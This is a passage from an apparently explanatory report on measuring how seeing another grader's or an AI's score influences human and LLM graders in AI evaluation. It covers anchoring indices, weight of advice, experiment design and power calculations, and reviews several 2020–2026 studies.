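Kohli also estimated that ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. The calculation could not detect whether people influenced one another, because it drew ten labels at random from each item's overall distribution of answers, which removes any link between particular people. The errors were correlated because some items mislead many people at once. Seeing another grader's score would be a further source of correlation.

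### How many graders does a benchmark need?

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more graders per item. They built a simulator from existing collections of human labels, including labels for toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. It generates answers for a pool of people and for two AI models, one that matches the people's answers and one that is deliberately worse. They then checked how many labels a statistical test needed to detect the difference.

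For every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models needed no more than 1,000 labels. These smallest budgets almost always included more than ten labels per item. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks*, their summary for Google, that the usual one, three or five graders are often too few.

The best number of labels per item depends heavily on what the team measures. One or two were best in most of the real datasets for testing whether a model matches the majority answer, but the best number for testing whether it matches the whole spread of human opinion was between 40 and 240. In the chatbot safety data, the majority test needed 1,000 labels and did best with one per conversation. The test of the spread needed only 500 labels but did best with 80 per conversation, which leaves about six conversations. That may be enough for a simulated test, but few teams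 would want to judge a chatbot's safety on so few conversations.

All of these numbers are for independent graders. The simulator draws each person's answer separately from the distribution for that item, so one answer never changes another. This is equivalent to setting w to zero in the two-grader model. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore other models of noise or test their recommendations on newly collected data. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), a companion study of numerical ratings, found that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures. It also treated each item's responses as an anonymous sample.

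A team that follows this advice but lets its graders see a score may have far fewer effective graders than it planned. If ten people move halfway towards the first grader's numerical score, they count as only about three independent graders, and adding more people can never raise that number above four. The problem is worse for a team that wants to measure the spread of opinion, because influence narrows that spread. When graders move halfway towards a common score, the distance between any two of their scores halves.

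In a follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) relaxed one part of the independence assumption. The same person labels many items and may be strict or lenient on all of them, so they resampled real labels in ways that preserved these habits. For the toxic comments, which people had labelled in batches of 20, the number of labels needed for the majority test rose from 500 to 2,500 once the simulation kept the batches together. For a measure based on the full spread of answers, it rose from 500 to 1,000.

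This dependence is between one person's scores on different items. The follow-up still does not model one grader changing another's score on the same item. If the graders in the original datasets had influenced one another, their scores would be closer together, and resampling their labels would reproduce that narrower spread as though it were genuine agreement.

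## How to measure the influence of a seen score

To find out whether its graders influence one another, a team has to randomize what each grader sees. Existing scores aren't enough. If the second grader can see the first score and usually agrees with it, the agreement could come from influence, but two graders who apply the same rubric to the same answer would often agree even if they worked independently.

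### Why existing scores cannot settle the question

Economists know this as the *reflection problem*. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, asked whether a researcher can tell, only from observing how people behave, if a group's average behaviour influences its members. He explained the name in a 2006 lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*. Someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together can't tell from the movements alone whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both. The observer needs to know something about optics to tell which, and watching for longer doesn't provide that knowledge.

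In Manski's terms, peer influence is an *endogenous effect*, in which people's behaviour depends on how others in their group behave. Agreement that comes from reading the same answer is a *correlated effect*, in which people behave alike because they share circumstances or characteristics. Manski's 1991 draft of the article also describes *exogenous effects*, which come from the group's characteristics and not its behaviour. For example, joining a team of senior toxicologists may make a grader stricter, even if the grader never sees their scores.

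In the two-grader model from the previous section, when the second grader moved halfway towards the first one's score, the first grader's scores had a variance of 2, the second's had a variance of 1.5, and the covariance was 1.5. Another pair who never see each other's scores could produce exactly the same variances and covariance. This would happen if the quality of their items has a variance of 1.5, the first grader's errors have a variance of 0.5, and the second grader makes no errors. If quality and errors follow a bell curve, nobody could tell from the scores which pair included a grader who was influenced, even with a million items.

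This explanation doesn't require a perfect second grader, which would be implausible, because "quality" here means whatever both graders respond to in the answer. If a confident tone misleads them equally, their scores will show the same pattern. The team could rule out this explanation if it knew how accurate the second grader is when working alone, but measuring that requires private scores and a trusted standard to compare them with.

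Manski's 1991 draft lists controlled experiments and people's own explanations of their behavior as two other kinds of evidence. Asking graders is easy, but a grader may not notice that seeing an 8 on her screen changed what she looked for in the answer.

### Showing a high score, a low score or none

In the simplest experiment, researchers randomly choose whether a grader sees a high score, a low score or no score beside an item. Apart from chance variation, the scores graders give in the three groups differ only because of what the graders saw, so a difference between the groups' averages is an effect of the seen score.

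The researcher has to choose how high and how low the seen scores should be. In 1995, Jacowitz and Kahneman had a calibration group make estimates without an anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for everyone else. *Anchoring effect*, a University of Cologne description of the standard procedure, puts the anchors about one standard deviation below and above the calibration group's average. An evaluation team could use private scores from a pilot study in the same way, which would keep the seen scores believable.

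The usual measure of the effect is the *anchoring index*:

anchoring index = (median under high anchor − median under low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose graders who see an 8 give a median score of 6, and graders who see a 3 give a median of 5. The anchoring index is then (6 − 5)/(8 − 3), or 0.2. It would be 0 if the seen score made no difference and 1 if everyone copied the score they saw. *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers' Price Judgment* gives 0 to 1 as the usual range. If all graders move the same share of the way towards the seen score, the index equals the influence weight w. The figure of 0.36 for Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment is also an anchoring index.

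Dividing the difference between estimates by the distance between the anchors makes experiments easier to compare. In *Anchoring Revisited*, estimates under high and low anchors differed by 1.31 standard deviations when the anchors were far apart and by 0.61 when they were close together. Without the division, the first result would suggest a much stronger tendency to follow anchors. But the division assumes that an anchor's effect grows in proportion to the distance, which may not hold if graders discount a score that seems absurd.

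Only a group that sees no score can show whether the high score, the low score or both had an effect. Some researchers leave this control group out because the anchoring index doesn't use it. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* gives a one-sided version of the index, which divides the distance from the control median to the anchored median by the distance from the control median to the anchor. If the control median in the grading example is 5, the index is (6 − 5)/(8 − 5), or 0.33, for the high score and (5 − 5)/(3 − 5), or 0, for the low one, so all of the influence came from the high score.

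The foodborne disease study used an official figure in place of a control median, because people in its pilot survey found it hard to guess how common the diseases were without a hint. Expert scores could serve the same purpose for graders, but this is risky. If the expert score is 4 and graders, who are usually a point too lenient, ignore the score they see and give a 5, the one-sided index is 0.5 for the high score and −1 for the low score of 3. The −1 wrongly suggests that graders moved away from the 3.

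Means work better than medians for this index on a five-point rubric, because a median usually changes in whole points. With seen scores of 2 and 4, an index based on medians would nearly always be 0, 0.5 or 1. Medians are useful when people guess the lengths of rivers and a few guesses are wildly wrong.

The index is also only an average, so a value of 0.2 calculated from means could come from graders who all move a fifth of the way toward the score they saw, or from one grader in five who copies it while the rest ignore it. A team would want to know which, since it could retrain or reassign one person who copies.

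Each grader can see high scores on some items and low scores on others, which prevents a strict grader from distorting the comparison. But a score seen on one item may still affect the grader on the next. In *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, 363 people answered one question after a high anchor and another after a low one. On the first question, the average estimate was 64.4 after the high anchor and 14.9 after the low one. On the second, the average was lower after the high anchor (34.7) than after the low one (49.0). People who got the low anchor second had got the high one first, so the first number may still have affected them, although the second question may just have worked badly. A grading study should therefore use many items, choose the condition at random for each, and check whether the first item alone gives a similar result.

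To measure how much the source of a score adds to its influence, a study can present the same 8 as a random number, an autograder's score or a colleague's score and compare the resulting grades. The study should leave out the usual question about whether the true value is higher or lower than the anchor, unless graders have to confirm or dispute a score in their normal work.

### Asking for a private score first

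To see how far one grader moves on one item, a researcher can collect a private score, reveal another score and let the grader revise. The result is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final score − private score) / (seen score − private score)

If a grader gives an item a 4, sees a score of 8 and changes hers to 5, her weight of advice is (5 − 4)/(8 − 4) = 0.25. This is the influence weight w for that item.

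The ratio becomes unstable when the private and seen scores are close. If the private score is 4 and the seen score is 5, moving up one point gives a weight of 1, the same as complete copying. If the seen score is 4.5, the same move gives a weight of 2. If both scores are 4, the ratio is undefined. These cases are common when graders agree reasonably well, and a few can dominate the average.

Researchers often discard unusual values. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* used a ratio of this kind for general-knowledge questions and removed the 12.57% of values that were below 0 or above 1. Removing such values can make a seen score appear to have an influence when it has none. If graders ignore a seen score of 8 but change their minds at random on a second reading, a private score of 4 might become a 3, a 4 or a 5 equally often. The ratios are −0.25, 0 and 0.25,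 which average to 0. Removing the negative one raises the average to 0.125.

A better summary keeps every item and gives more weight to those where the two scores are far apart. It is the slope of a line through zero, fitted to the grader's movement against the distance to the seen score. The slope equals the sum of movement times distance across all items, divided by the sum of the squared distances.

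| Private score | Seen score | Final score | Distance | Movement | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0 | 0.00 |

The average of the three ratios is 0.42. The slope is (4 + 1 + 0)/(16 + 1 + 4), or 0.24, because the second item no longer counts as much as the first.

Neither summary accounts for people changing their scores when they reread an answer. An unusually low private score may be partly a slip, which a second reading will tend to correct. Another grader's score is likely to be higher, so the correction looks like influence. The experiment therefore needs a control group that revises without seeing another grader's score. Suppose the control group's average rises from 4 to 4.4, while the average of those who see an 8 rises from 4 to 5. The second group would have reached 4.4 anyway, so the 8 moved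 them 0.6 of the remaining 3.6 points, which gives a weight of 0.17 instead of 0.25.

Writing down a private score first may also make a grader less willing to change it, as it apparently did with Deutsch and Gerard's students. A weight of advice of 0.17 could therefore understate the influence in a workflow where graders see the other score before they read the answer. For that workflow, the experiment that shows graders a high score, a low score or no score is the better test.

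These ratios may not reliably identify the most suggestible graders. In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, anchors influenced the answers to 14 of 18 questions, even though the researchers had explained anchoring to the participants and asked them to resist it. But none of the four ways of scoring each person's susceptibility was reliable. The best had very low reliability, and the other three had negative reliability. A grader with a high ratio on one set of questions could well have a low ratio on the next.

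### Using real scores in random order

Both designs so far change what graders normally see. A team whose second graders already see the first score can instead estimate its influence by randomising who grades first. Suppose a strict grader scores one point lower, on average, than a lenient one. If the team randomly assigns one of them to score each item first, the next grader will see scores that average one point lower after the strict grader, and this difference will not be due to the items. If the next grader's own scores average 0.3 points lower after the strict grader, the influence weight is 0.3/1, or 0.3.

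All of the scores are real, so nobody deceives anyone. But graders on a well-trained team are about equally strict, and dividing by the small difference in their strictness makes the estimate imprecise. The next grader may also know that the first one is strict and allow for it. If the first grader leaves comments, those may influence the next grader too, in addition to the score.

Comparing the average first score with the average second score doesn't measure the influence of a seen score. If first scores are too high as often as too low, they raise second scores about as often as they lower them, so the averages stay the same even if the people grading second copy every score they see.

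The team can learn more by hiding the first score on a random half of the items. Using the numbers from the two-grader model, when the score is hidden, each extra point in the first score goes with an extra 0.5 points in the second, because both partly reflect quality. If the second grader moves a share w of the way when she can see the first score, this slope becomes

slope when visible = (1 − w) × slope when hidden + w

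With w = 0.5, the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A team that observed those two slopes could calculate w as (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Comparing the two halves solves the reflection problem because their items and graders differ only by chance, and the only other difference is whether the second grader sees the first score. But real first scores are usually close to what the second grader would have given anyway, so the team needs many items to measure the slopes well.

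### Planted scores and deception

A researcher who wants larger and more predictable differences can plant scores by inventing them and presenting them as another grader's. The researcher then controls how far each seen score is from the answer's likely quality and can make sure that high scores don't go mainly to good answers.

A grader would do best to ignore a planted score chosen at random. But she doesn't know it is random, and she may move halfway towards it, as she should if it came from an equally skilled colleague. The experiment can therefore show how strongly she is influenced by a score she believes is a colleague's, but not whether she trusts her real colleagues too much.

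Planting scores also means lying to graders. At a minimum, they should agree beforehand to a study in which some information may be inaccurate, learn afterwards which scores were false, and be able to withdraw their data. The researcher should keep the affected scores out of any real evaluation, since a planted score that marks a dangerous output as safe could lead a team to pass it. Even with these precautions, graders who learn of the deception may distrust even accurate scores on later projects.

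Researchers can sometimes vary the score a grader sees without lying to graders. If five graders gave an item 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, researchers can show either the 3 or the 8, chosen at random, and truthfully describe it as one grader's score. This only works for items on which graders disagree. Researchers can also tell graders that the number is random, as Strack and Mussweiler did, but that tests only the effect of the number itself.

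### How many graders does a study need?

Suppose a team wants to detect a difference of 0.5 points between graders who see a high score and graders who see a low one, and that scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. Researchers usually aim for 80% *power*, meaning that a study would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five. They also accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference in either direction. A common rule of thumb gives the number of independent scores per group, or *arm*, as

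16 × (standard deviation / difference)² = 16 × (1.5 / 0.5)² = 144

The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% power. Halving the difference to 0.25 points would quadruple the number to 576.

However, scores from the same grader are not independent. If each grader scores 20 items, and any two of a grader's scores have a correlation of 0.2 because some graders are stricter than others, the team has to multiply the required number of scores by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2, or 4.8. It then needs about 691 scores per arm, or 35 graders, for a total of 70 graders across the two arms. A third arm with no seen score brings the total to 105.

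Giving each grader more items barely reduces the number of graders needed. With 40 items each, the team would need 32 graders per arm instead of 35, but the number of scores would rise to about 1,270. However many items each grader scored, the team would need at least 29 graders per arm, because each grader's strictness would still affect all of their scores.

Randomising the seen score separately for each item helps much more, because every grader then sees high scores on half of their items and low scores on the other half. A strict grader is strict in both arms, so the strictness cancels when the team subtracts one average from the other. On the same assumptions, 12 graders with 20 items each would be enough, provided that a seen score doesn't affect later items and all graders are about equally easy to influence. If some graders copy the score and others ignore it, the team needs more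 graders to estimate a typical effect.

A wider gap between the seen scores also makes weaker influence easier to detect. A 0.5-point difference in graders' scores corresponds to an anchoring index of 0.1 if the seen scores are five points apart, but 0.25 if they are two points apart.

Testing whether a seen score influences graders more on difficult items than on easy ones takes far more data than testing for an average effect. If the items are split evenly between the two groups, detecting a 0.5-point difference between the effects takes about four times as many scores as detecting a 0.5-point average effect. A study designed only to detect an average effect will therefore usually be too small to show what strengthens it.

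### Adding the seen score to a model of graders

With many graders, items and AI systems, a statistical model uses the data better than a comparison of averages. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes such a model, designed to compare autograders with human graders. The model has no term for a seen score, but its structure makes one easy to add.

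In the model, a grader has a continuous impression of each answer, and *cutpoints* divide the range of impressions into the scores on the rubric. An impression between the third and fourth cutpoints produces a score of 4. If φ is the centre of the grader's impressions of an answer and *c*ⱼ is the cutpoint above score *j*, the log-odds of a score of *j* or lower are *c*ⱼ − φ. Because the model estimates the cutpoints from the data, moving from 5 to 6 need not take the same change in impression as moving from 9 to 10. This helps when studying influence because a grader who would have given a 10 can't move any higher.

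In its simplest forms, φ is a sum of terms for the grader's leniency, the AI system that wrote the answer and the item. A seen-score term could extend it like this:

φ = β₀ + grader + system + item + V × [τ + λ × (seen score − *m*)]

Here β₀ is the overall average and V is 1 if the grader saw a score and 0 otherwise. The constant *m* is a reference point, such as the middle of the scale. The coefficient τ is the effect of seeing a score equal to *m*, and λ is the extra effect of each point the seen score is above *m*.

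Suppose λ is 0.2, τ is 0, and a grader sees a score three points above *m*. Then φ rises by 0.6, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by about 1.8. A 30% chance of giving a 7 or more becomes about 44%. Since λ is on the scale of impressions, not scores, it isn't the same as w. To translate λ into an anchoring index, the team can use the fitted model to simulate scores under a high and a low seen score, and calculate the index from those.

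The team can let the pull vary with the circumstances by replacing λ with a sum:

λ = λ₀ + λ₁ × difficulty + λ₂ × workload + λ₃ × autograder + *u*

A positive λ₁ would mean that graders follow the seen score more on difficult items. The variable "autograder" is 1 if an autograder supplied the score and 0 if a person did, and *u* is each grader's departure from the average. Dubois and colleagues use a similar structure to estimate how strongly each grader favours longer answers. This structure treats the graders' tendencies as draws from a common distribution, so an extreme estimate based on a few scores moves towards the average. The team should measure difficulty from other graders' private scores, because influence would narrow the disagreement in the experiment's own scores and make difficult items look easy.

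The model is *Bayesian*, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each coefficient and narrows it using the data. Dubois and colleagues recommend fitting the model with and without a term, comparing how well the two versions predict data left out of the fitting, then checking whether the term's likely range excludes zero. To support a claim that an effect is negligible, they describe choosing a range of effects too small to matter, commonly −0.18 to 0.18 on the log-odds scale, and checking whether the whole likely range falls inside it. A team could use this check to argue that its graders are practically independent, which a non-significant result doesn't show.

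The fitted model can also correct the agreement figures. In one example, Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's leniency from the predictions to find out why graders disagreed, and agreement rose substantially. Setting V to 0 for every score in the extended model would instead estimate how closely graders would have agreed if nobody had seen a score.

All of the examples use simulated data, so the model's performance with real graders is still unknown. The extra term also does not solve the reflection problem, so the team still has to randomise the seen scores. If these are simply the scores that earlier graders gave, λ will also include the effect of whatever both graders noticed in the answer, and the estimate will be too high.

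### Two experiments on autograders

Two 2026 experiments used language models as graders, and researchers could adapt their designs for people. The results are about models, not people, and none of the models tested is among today's strongest.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. They used three versions of the prompt. The first contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. The second added that the answer was a revision. The third added an attempt number and an earlier score, drawn at random from 0 to 3.99. They ran each combination of model, text and prompt 100 times at each of four settings for output randomness. This made 192,000 evaluations, of which 185,271 produced a usable score.

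Scores were lower with the full prompt than with the plain one, and for seven of the eight models the difference was larger than chance variation between texts would explain. The average score fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B. The pass rate fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

The revision-only prompt was meant to separate the effect of the framing from that of the score, but it does so only partly because the full prompt also adds an attempt number and changes the layout. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore don't attribute the remaining difference to the score alone. They suggest a matched prompt containing an irrelevant number. For human graders, the control screen could show an item number in the box where the score would otherwise appear.

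A further test shows why an experiment needs a group that sees no score. GPT-4.1 scored one summary many times, with an earlier score of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. Each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by 0.27, and the average was 0.43 lower than with no earlier score. When an instruction to disregard earlier scores was added, the size of the earlier score stopped mattering, but the average was still 0.46 lower than with no earlier score. Comparing only high and low earlier scores would have made the instruction appear to work perfectly. With the instruction, λ in the extended model would be about zero and τ would be negative.

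The earlier scores were all below the pass mark, so the experiment can't show whether a high one would raise a model's scores. A human study should include both high and low earlier scores. It should also calculate uncertainty as Kapetanovic and colleagues did. They treated the 20 texts as the sample, not the 185,271 scores, because running a model again on the same text gives little idea of how it would score another.

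Many safety evaluations use labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" instead of scores, so a grader can't move partway toward an earlier answer. Researchers can instead count how often graders switch to a planted wrong label. Kapetanovic and colleagues did this with 219 messages from a compliance system. GPT-4.1 labelled 167 of them correctly when it saw no earlier label, and 17 of those changed to the planted wrong label when it saw one. Because a grader may choose the wrong label even without seeing it, the researchers also compared the overall rates. GPT-4.1 chose the planted label for 11.4% of the messages without seeing it and 18.7% after seeing it.

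Autograders that evaluate groups of AI agents may see the agents' discussion as well as the final answer. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested how this affects the score. A model answered a question, then answered it again after seeing replies from six invented people, who were all right, all wrong or evenly split. Six autograders rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once with the replies hidden and once with them visible. Because the answer was the same both times, any systematic difference in the ratings had to come from seeing the replies. The autograders saw other people's answers, not their scores, so the experiment measured a less direct influence than that of a seen score.

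In a control condition, the model answered a second time without seeing any replies, much as human graders might revise their scores without a reveal. Guerra and colleagues also fitted an ordered model with a term that applied only when the replies were visible, much like the seen-score term above, and that had a separate value for each autograder. A positive value meant that visible replies raised the rating when they were all correct and lowered it when they were all wrong. On one set of questions, the value was 0.64 for Mistral-7B, close to zero for Qwen2.5-7B and negative for the other four. An average across autograders would have hidden much of this difference because the effects went in opposite directions.

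Guerra and colleagues also checked the rating scale using answers they knew to be right or wrong. Four of the autograders gave right answers an average of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32 when they didn't have the benchmark's correct answer. When they had it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. Adding items of known quality to a human study would show whether graders move towards the truth when they follow a seen score. None of the influence measures can show this on its own.

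A model can rate the same answer twice in separate sessions without remembering the first rating, but a person would probably remember it. Instead of asking each person to rate an answer twice, researchers could randomly divide the graders into two groups. For half of the answers, the first group would see the other score and the second would not, and the groups would swap for the rest.

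## Experiments with people who rate or label machine output

People who judge machine output usually move towards a score or label that they see first. In some of the experiments that show this, people saw a reference answer with a number attached. In others they saw a model's labels or error marks, and in one they saw a colleague's work. Few of the experiments included a trusted answer to compare the judgements with, so it is often hard to tell whether the shift made the judgements better or worse.

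### A reference reply worth 100

The earliest direct test was *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020), in which 77 crowd workers read 50 Reddit conversations, each followed by replies from three chatbots. The workers rated each reply's readability and its coherence, meaning how well it fitted the conversation, using any numbers they liked. The researchers randomly assigned 41 of them to also see a reference reply from the original conversation, shown with a score of 100 for both qualities.

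Workers who saw the reference gave higher ratings. Ratings averaged 72.94 with the reference and 58.92 without it when both questions were on one screen, and 69.02 and 61.25 when each question had its own screen. The one-sided anchoring index is therefore 0.34 for the first layout and 0.20 for the second. Here a high number raised people's ratings, whereas Kapetanovic and colleagues gave autograders only low earlier scores.

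A good human reply could easily have made the chatbots' replies look worse by comparison, so the increase suggests that the number mattered more than the text. But every worker who saw the number also saw the text, and Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. The number also gave workers a reference point for the scale. Without it, two workers could agree that a reply was good while one gave it a 60 and the other a 90. Some of the increase may come from a clearer scale rather than a changed opinion of the replies.

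A common scale could also make workers agree more. Santhanam and colleagues measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, calculated on the logarithms of the ratings:

| Screen layout | Reference reply | Workers | Readability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions together | Hidden | 18 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Both questions together | Shown | 22 | 0.921 | 0.855 |
| One question at a time | Hidden | 18 | 0.874 | 0.151 |
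| One question at a time | Shown | 19 | 0.835 | 0.727 |

Agreement was higher with the reference in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, readability with one question per screen, it fell slightly, from 0.874 to 0.835. The rise in agreement on coherence from 0.151 to 0.727, which looks like the strongest evidence for anchoring, depends on a control group with strangely low agreement. Other workers who saw no reference reached 0.76 on coherence when both questions were on one screen. There is no obvious reason why moving a question to its own screen would lower agreement so much, and with only 18 people, a few erratic raters could have caused the drop.

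The results for smaller subgroups are weaker still. Among workers who saw both questions together and no reference, the slower ones gave an average rating of 39.65 and the faster ones 71.19. With the reference, both groups averaged about 73. This could mean that slower workers are easier to influence, but some subgroups contain only four or five people. Two of the paper's tables also give different counts of fast and slow workers in three of the four conditions. Workers with experience of similar studies seemed more susceptible with one screen layout and less susceptible with the other.

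Santhanam and colleagues call the study exploratory. No grader saw another grader's score. The chatbots were small models trained on Reddit threads, and such models are known for dull, generic replies. Graders of current models read much longer and more fluent answers, whose faults are harder to spot.

### How GPT-4's score rose without GPT-4 changing

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a much larger experiment and registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 410 people online, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The participants labeled excerpts from community conversations rather than grading AI answers, but researchers often use labels like these to score models. In the main set, New Yorkers talked about the pandemic and vaccines, and annotators chose from 20 themes, such as whether a speaker's employer had influenced their health decisions.

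Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts in each condition. The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw a list of labels from GPT-4 under the heading "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same list under "Suggested tags from AI". A fourth group saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted among the answer options.

A label counted as correct if at least three of the five annotators chose it. Without suggestions, majorities chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, they chose between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. All five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain-text version with labels from another model, Llama 3.1, and majorities accepted 65% of them.

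Majority voting magnifies changes in individual behaviour. If each annotator's chance of choosing a suggested label rose from 45% to 70% for every label, the share of suggested labels chosen by a majority would rise from 41% to 84%. Unanimous agreement was more common than this calculation implies, so the chance clearly varied between excerpts. Still, the majorities could have matched GPT-4 this closely without annotators copying nearly every suggestion.

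Schroeder and colleagues then measured GPT-4's performance with a statistic called *F1*. It combines *precision*, the share of the model's labels that are in the answer key, with *recall*, the share of labels in the key that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect model has an F1 of 1. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when the answer key came from the control group and 0.79 when it came from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the whole increase was due to the change in the key. Llama's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the key came from people who had seen Llama's labels. For one theme, trust in community organisations, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

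The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. In the control group, majorities found four excerpts in which someone based a health decision on data, which made this the rarest of the three personal motivations on the list. In the group that saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, majorities found 19 such excerpts, and this motivation tied for second.

Schroeder and colleagues expected suggestions to save time but found no evidence that they did. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without suggestions, 66 seconds with highlighted labels and about 78 seconds with text suggestions. However, those who saw suggestions also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were, so they may have labelled faster and spent the extra time on that question. They were no more likely to fail simple checks of whether they understood the task,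 and they reported more confidence in their answers.

Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. They rated the suggestions about as helpful as the other groups did and took about as long. All three formats produced overlaps between 81% and 87%, so disclosure can't have changed the overlap by more than six points. Some annotators in the other groups may have guessed the source. No group believed the labels came from a person, so the experiment can't show whether a colleague's suggestion would have had more influence than an AI's.

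### Trained assessors who could see an AI's verdict

Crowd workers choosing among vague themes may be unusually easy to influence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes trained assessors doing a better-defined task on real AI answers. TREC is an annual evaluation of search technology, and the US standards agency NIST supplied the assessors. In 2024, 45 systems answered questions and cited sources for their statements. The assessors decided whether the first source cited for a sentence supported it fully, partially or not at all.

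The assessors worked from scratch on 22 topics and could see the verdicts of an autograder, GPT-4o, on another 14. Their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% of the time when they could see its verdicts.

The second set covered different topics, which may have made agreement easier, but the change in the mix of verdicts explains very little of the increase. GPT-4o gave slightly fewer "partial" verdicts on the second set (32% instead of 36%), and assessors working from scratch had disagreed with those most often. If assessors had agreed with each type of verdict as often as before, the new mix would have raised the overall match to only 57%. The topics may also have differed in other ways.

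Agreement changed most on GPT-4o's "partial" verdicts. Assessors agreed with a third of them when working from scratch and with 59% when they could see them. Contradictions in which GPT-4o found full support and the assessor found none barely changed, making up 5.9% of all labels on the first set and 6.3% on the second. Assessors seem to have overruled GPT-4o when they were sure it was wrong and deferred to it on borderline cases.

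The assessors may have been right to defer to GPT-4o. Thakur and colleagues had an independent judge label 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the original assessors from scratch. On the first set of topics, the judge matched GPT-4o on 51% of them and the original assessor on 31%. On the second, the figures were 52% and 37%. Assessors had sometimes missed a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, and seeing GPT-4o's verdict could have led them to go back and look for it.

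However, the independent judge reviewed only the items where the two labels disagreed. When an assessor copied a wrong verdict, the labels matched and the judge never saw the item. To find copied mistakes, Thakur and colleagues would also have had to check a sample of the items where the labels agreed.

### Translators who saw marked errors

In machine translation research, professional translators evaluate output by marking its errors. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GPT-4 mark suspected errors in German translations of English texts before 21 professional translators evaluated them. The translators corrected the marks and then gave each translation their own score from 0 to 100, without seeing a score from GPT-4.

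Zouhar and colleagues compared translators who scored machine translations with GPT-4's error marks in front of them and translators who marked the errors themselves. Those with GPT-4's marks gave an average score of 76.7, compared with 81.8 from the others. They ended up with 1.63 errors per segment, close to GPT-4's own 1.51, while those without the marks found only 0.45. The correlation between two translators' scores was 0.533 with GPT-4's marks and 0.376 without them. Translators who repeated some of the work two months later also agreed more closely with their own earlier scores if they had GPT-4's marks. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to everyone starting from the same marks.

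There is also some evidence that assistance improved the scores. Other experts had already evaluated the same translations separately, and the assisted scores correlated more closely with theirs than the unassisted scores did. This suggests that the assisted translators were better at distinguishing good translations from bad ones. But a correlation doesn't change if every score drops by five points, so it can't show whether the assisted or unassisted average was more accurate.

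To check whether the translators were paying attention, the researchers added errors to some translations and left those errors unmarked. Translators working with GPT-4's marks highlighted the added errors 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those working alone. But they scored the altered version below the original in 76% of cases, compared with 86% for those working alone. They also accepted fewer of GPT-4's marks after encountering one of the added errors, 73% instead of 84%.

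Zouhar and colleagues conclude that the translators did not rely too heavily on the AI. Their attention checks support this only for errors that the AI overlooked, because the checks included no false marks. The researchers also warn that the method may favour translation systems built on the same model as the assistant. A GPT-4 system ranked first in the assisted ranking, and also when GPT-4 did all the marking.

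In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) planted false error marks. Their experiment at Google also comes closest to showing expert graders one another's scores. Three professional translators first marked errors in each document separately. Later, one reviewed their own marks while the other two swapped. Two of the three also reviewed marks from AI systems, one built on GPT-4 and the other on Gemini 1.0 Pro. The researchers assigned these roles at random and did not tell the translators where the marks came from. The translators saw no scores, because the method calculates them afterwards from the number and severity of the errors.

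| Marks under review | Language pair | Kept unchanged | New marks per 100 existing ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | Chinese–English | 81.3% | 30.1 |
| Their own | English–German | 83.4% | 41.0 |
| A colleague's | Chinese–English | 61.9% | 59.2 |
| A colleague's | English–German | 67.3% | 54.6 |
| An AI system's | Chinese–English | 48.0% | 173.8 |
| An AI system's | English–German | 47.5% | 202.1 |

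Translators changed or deleted about a third of their colleagues' error marks, so they weren't simply approving them. They added the most marks when reviewing the AI's, partly because the AI systems had found far fewer errors than people had. They also found new errors when they reviewed their own marks, so some of the change comes from looking a second time.

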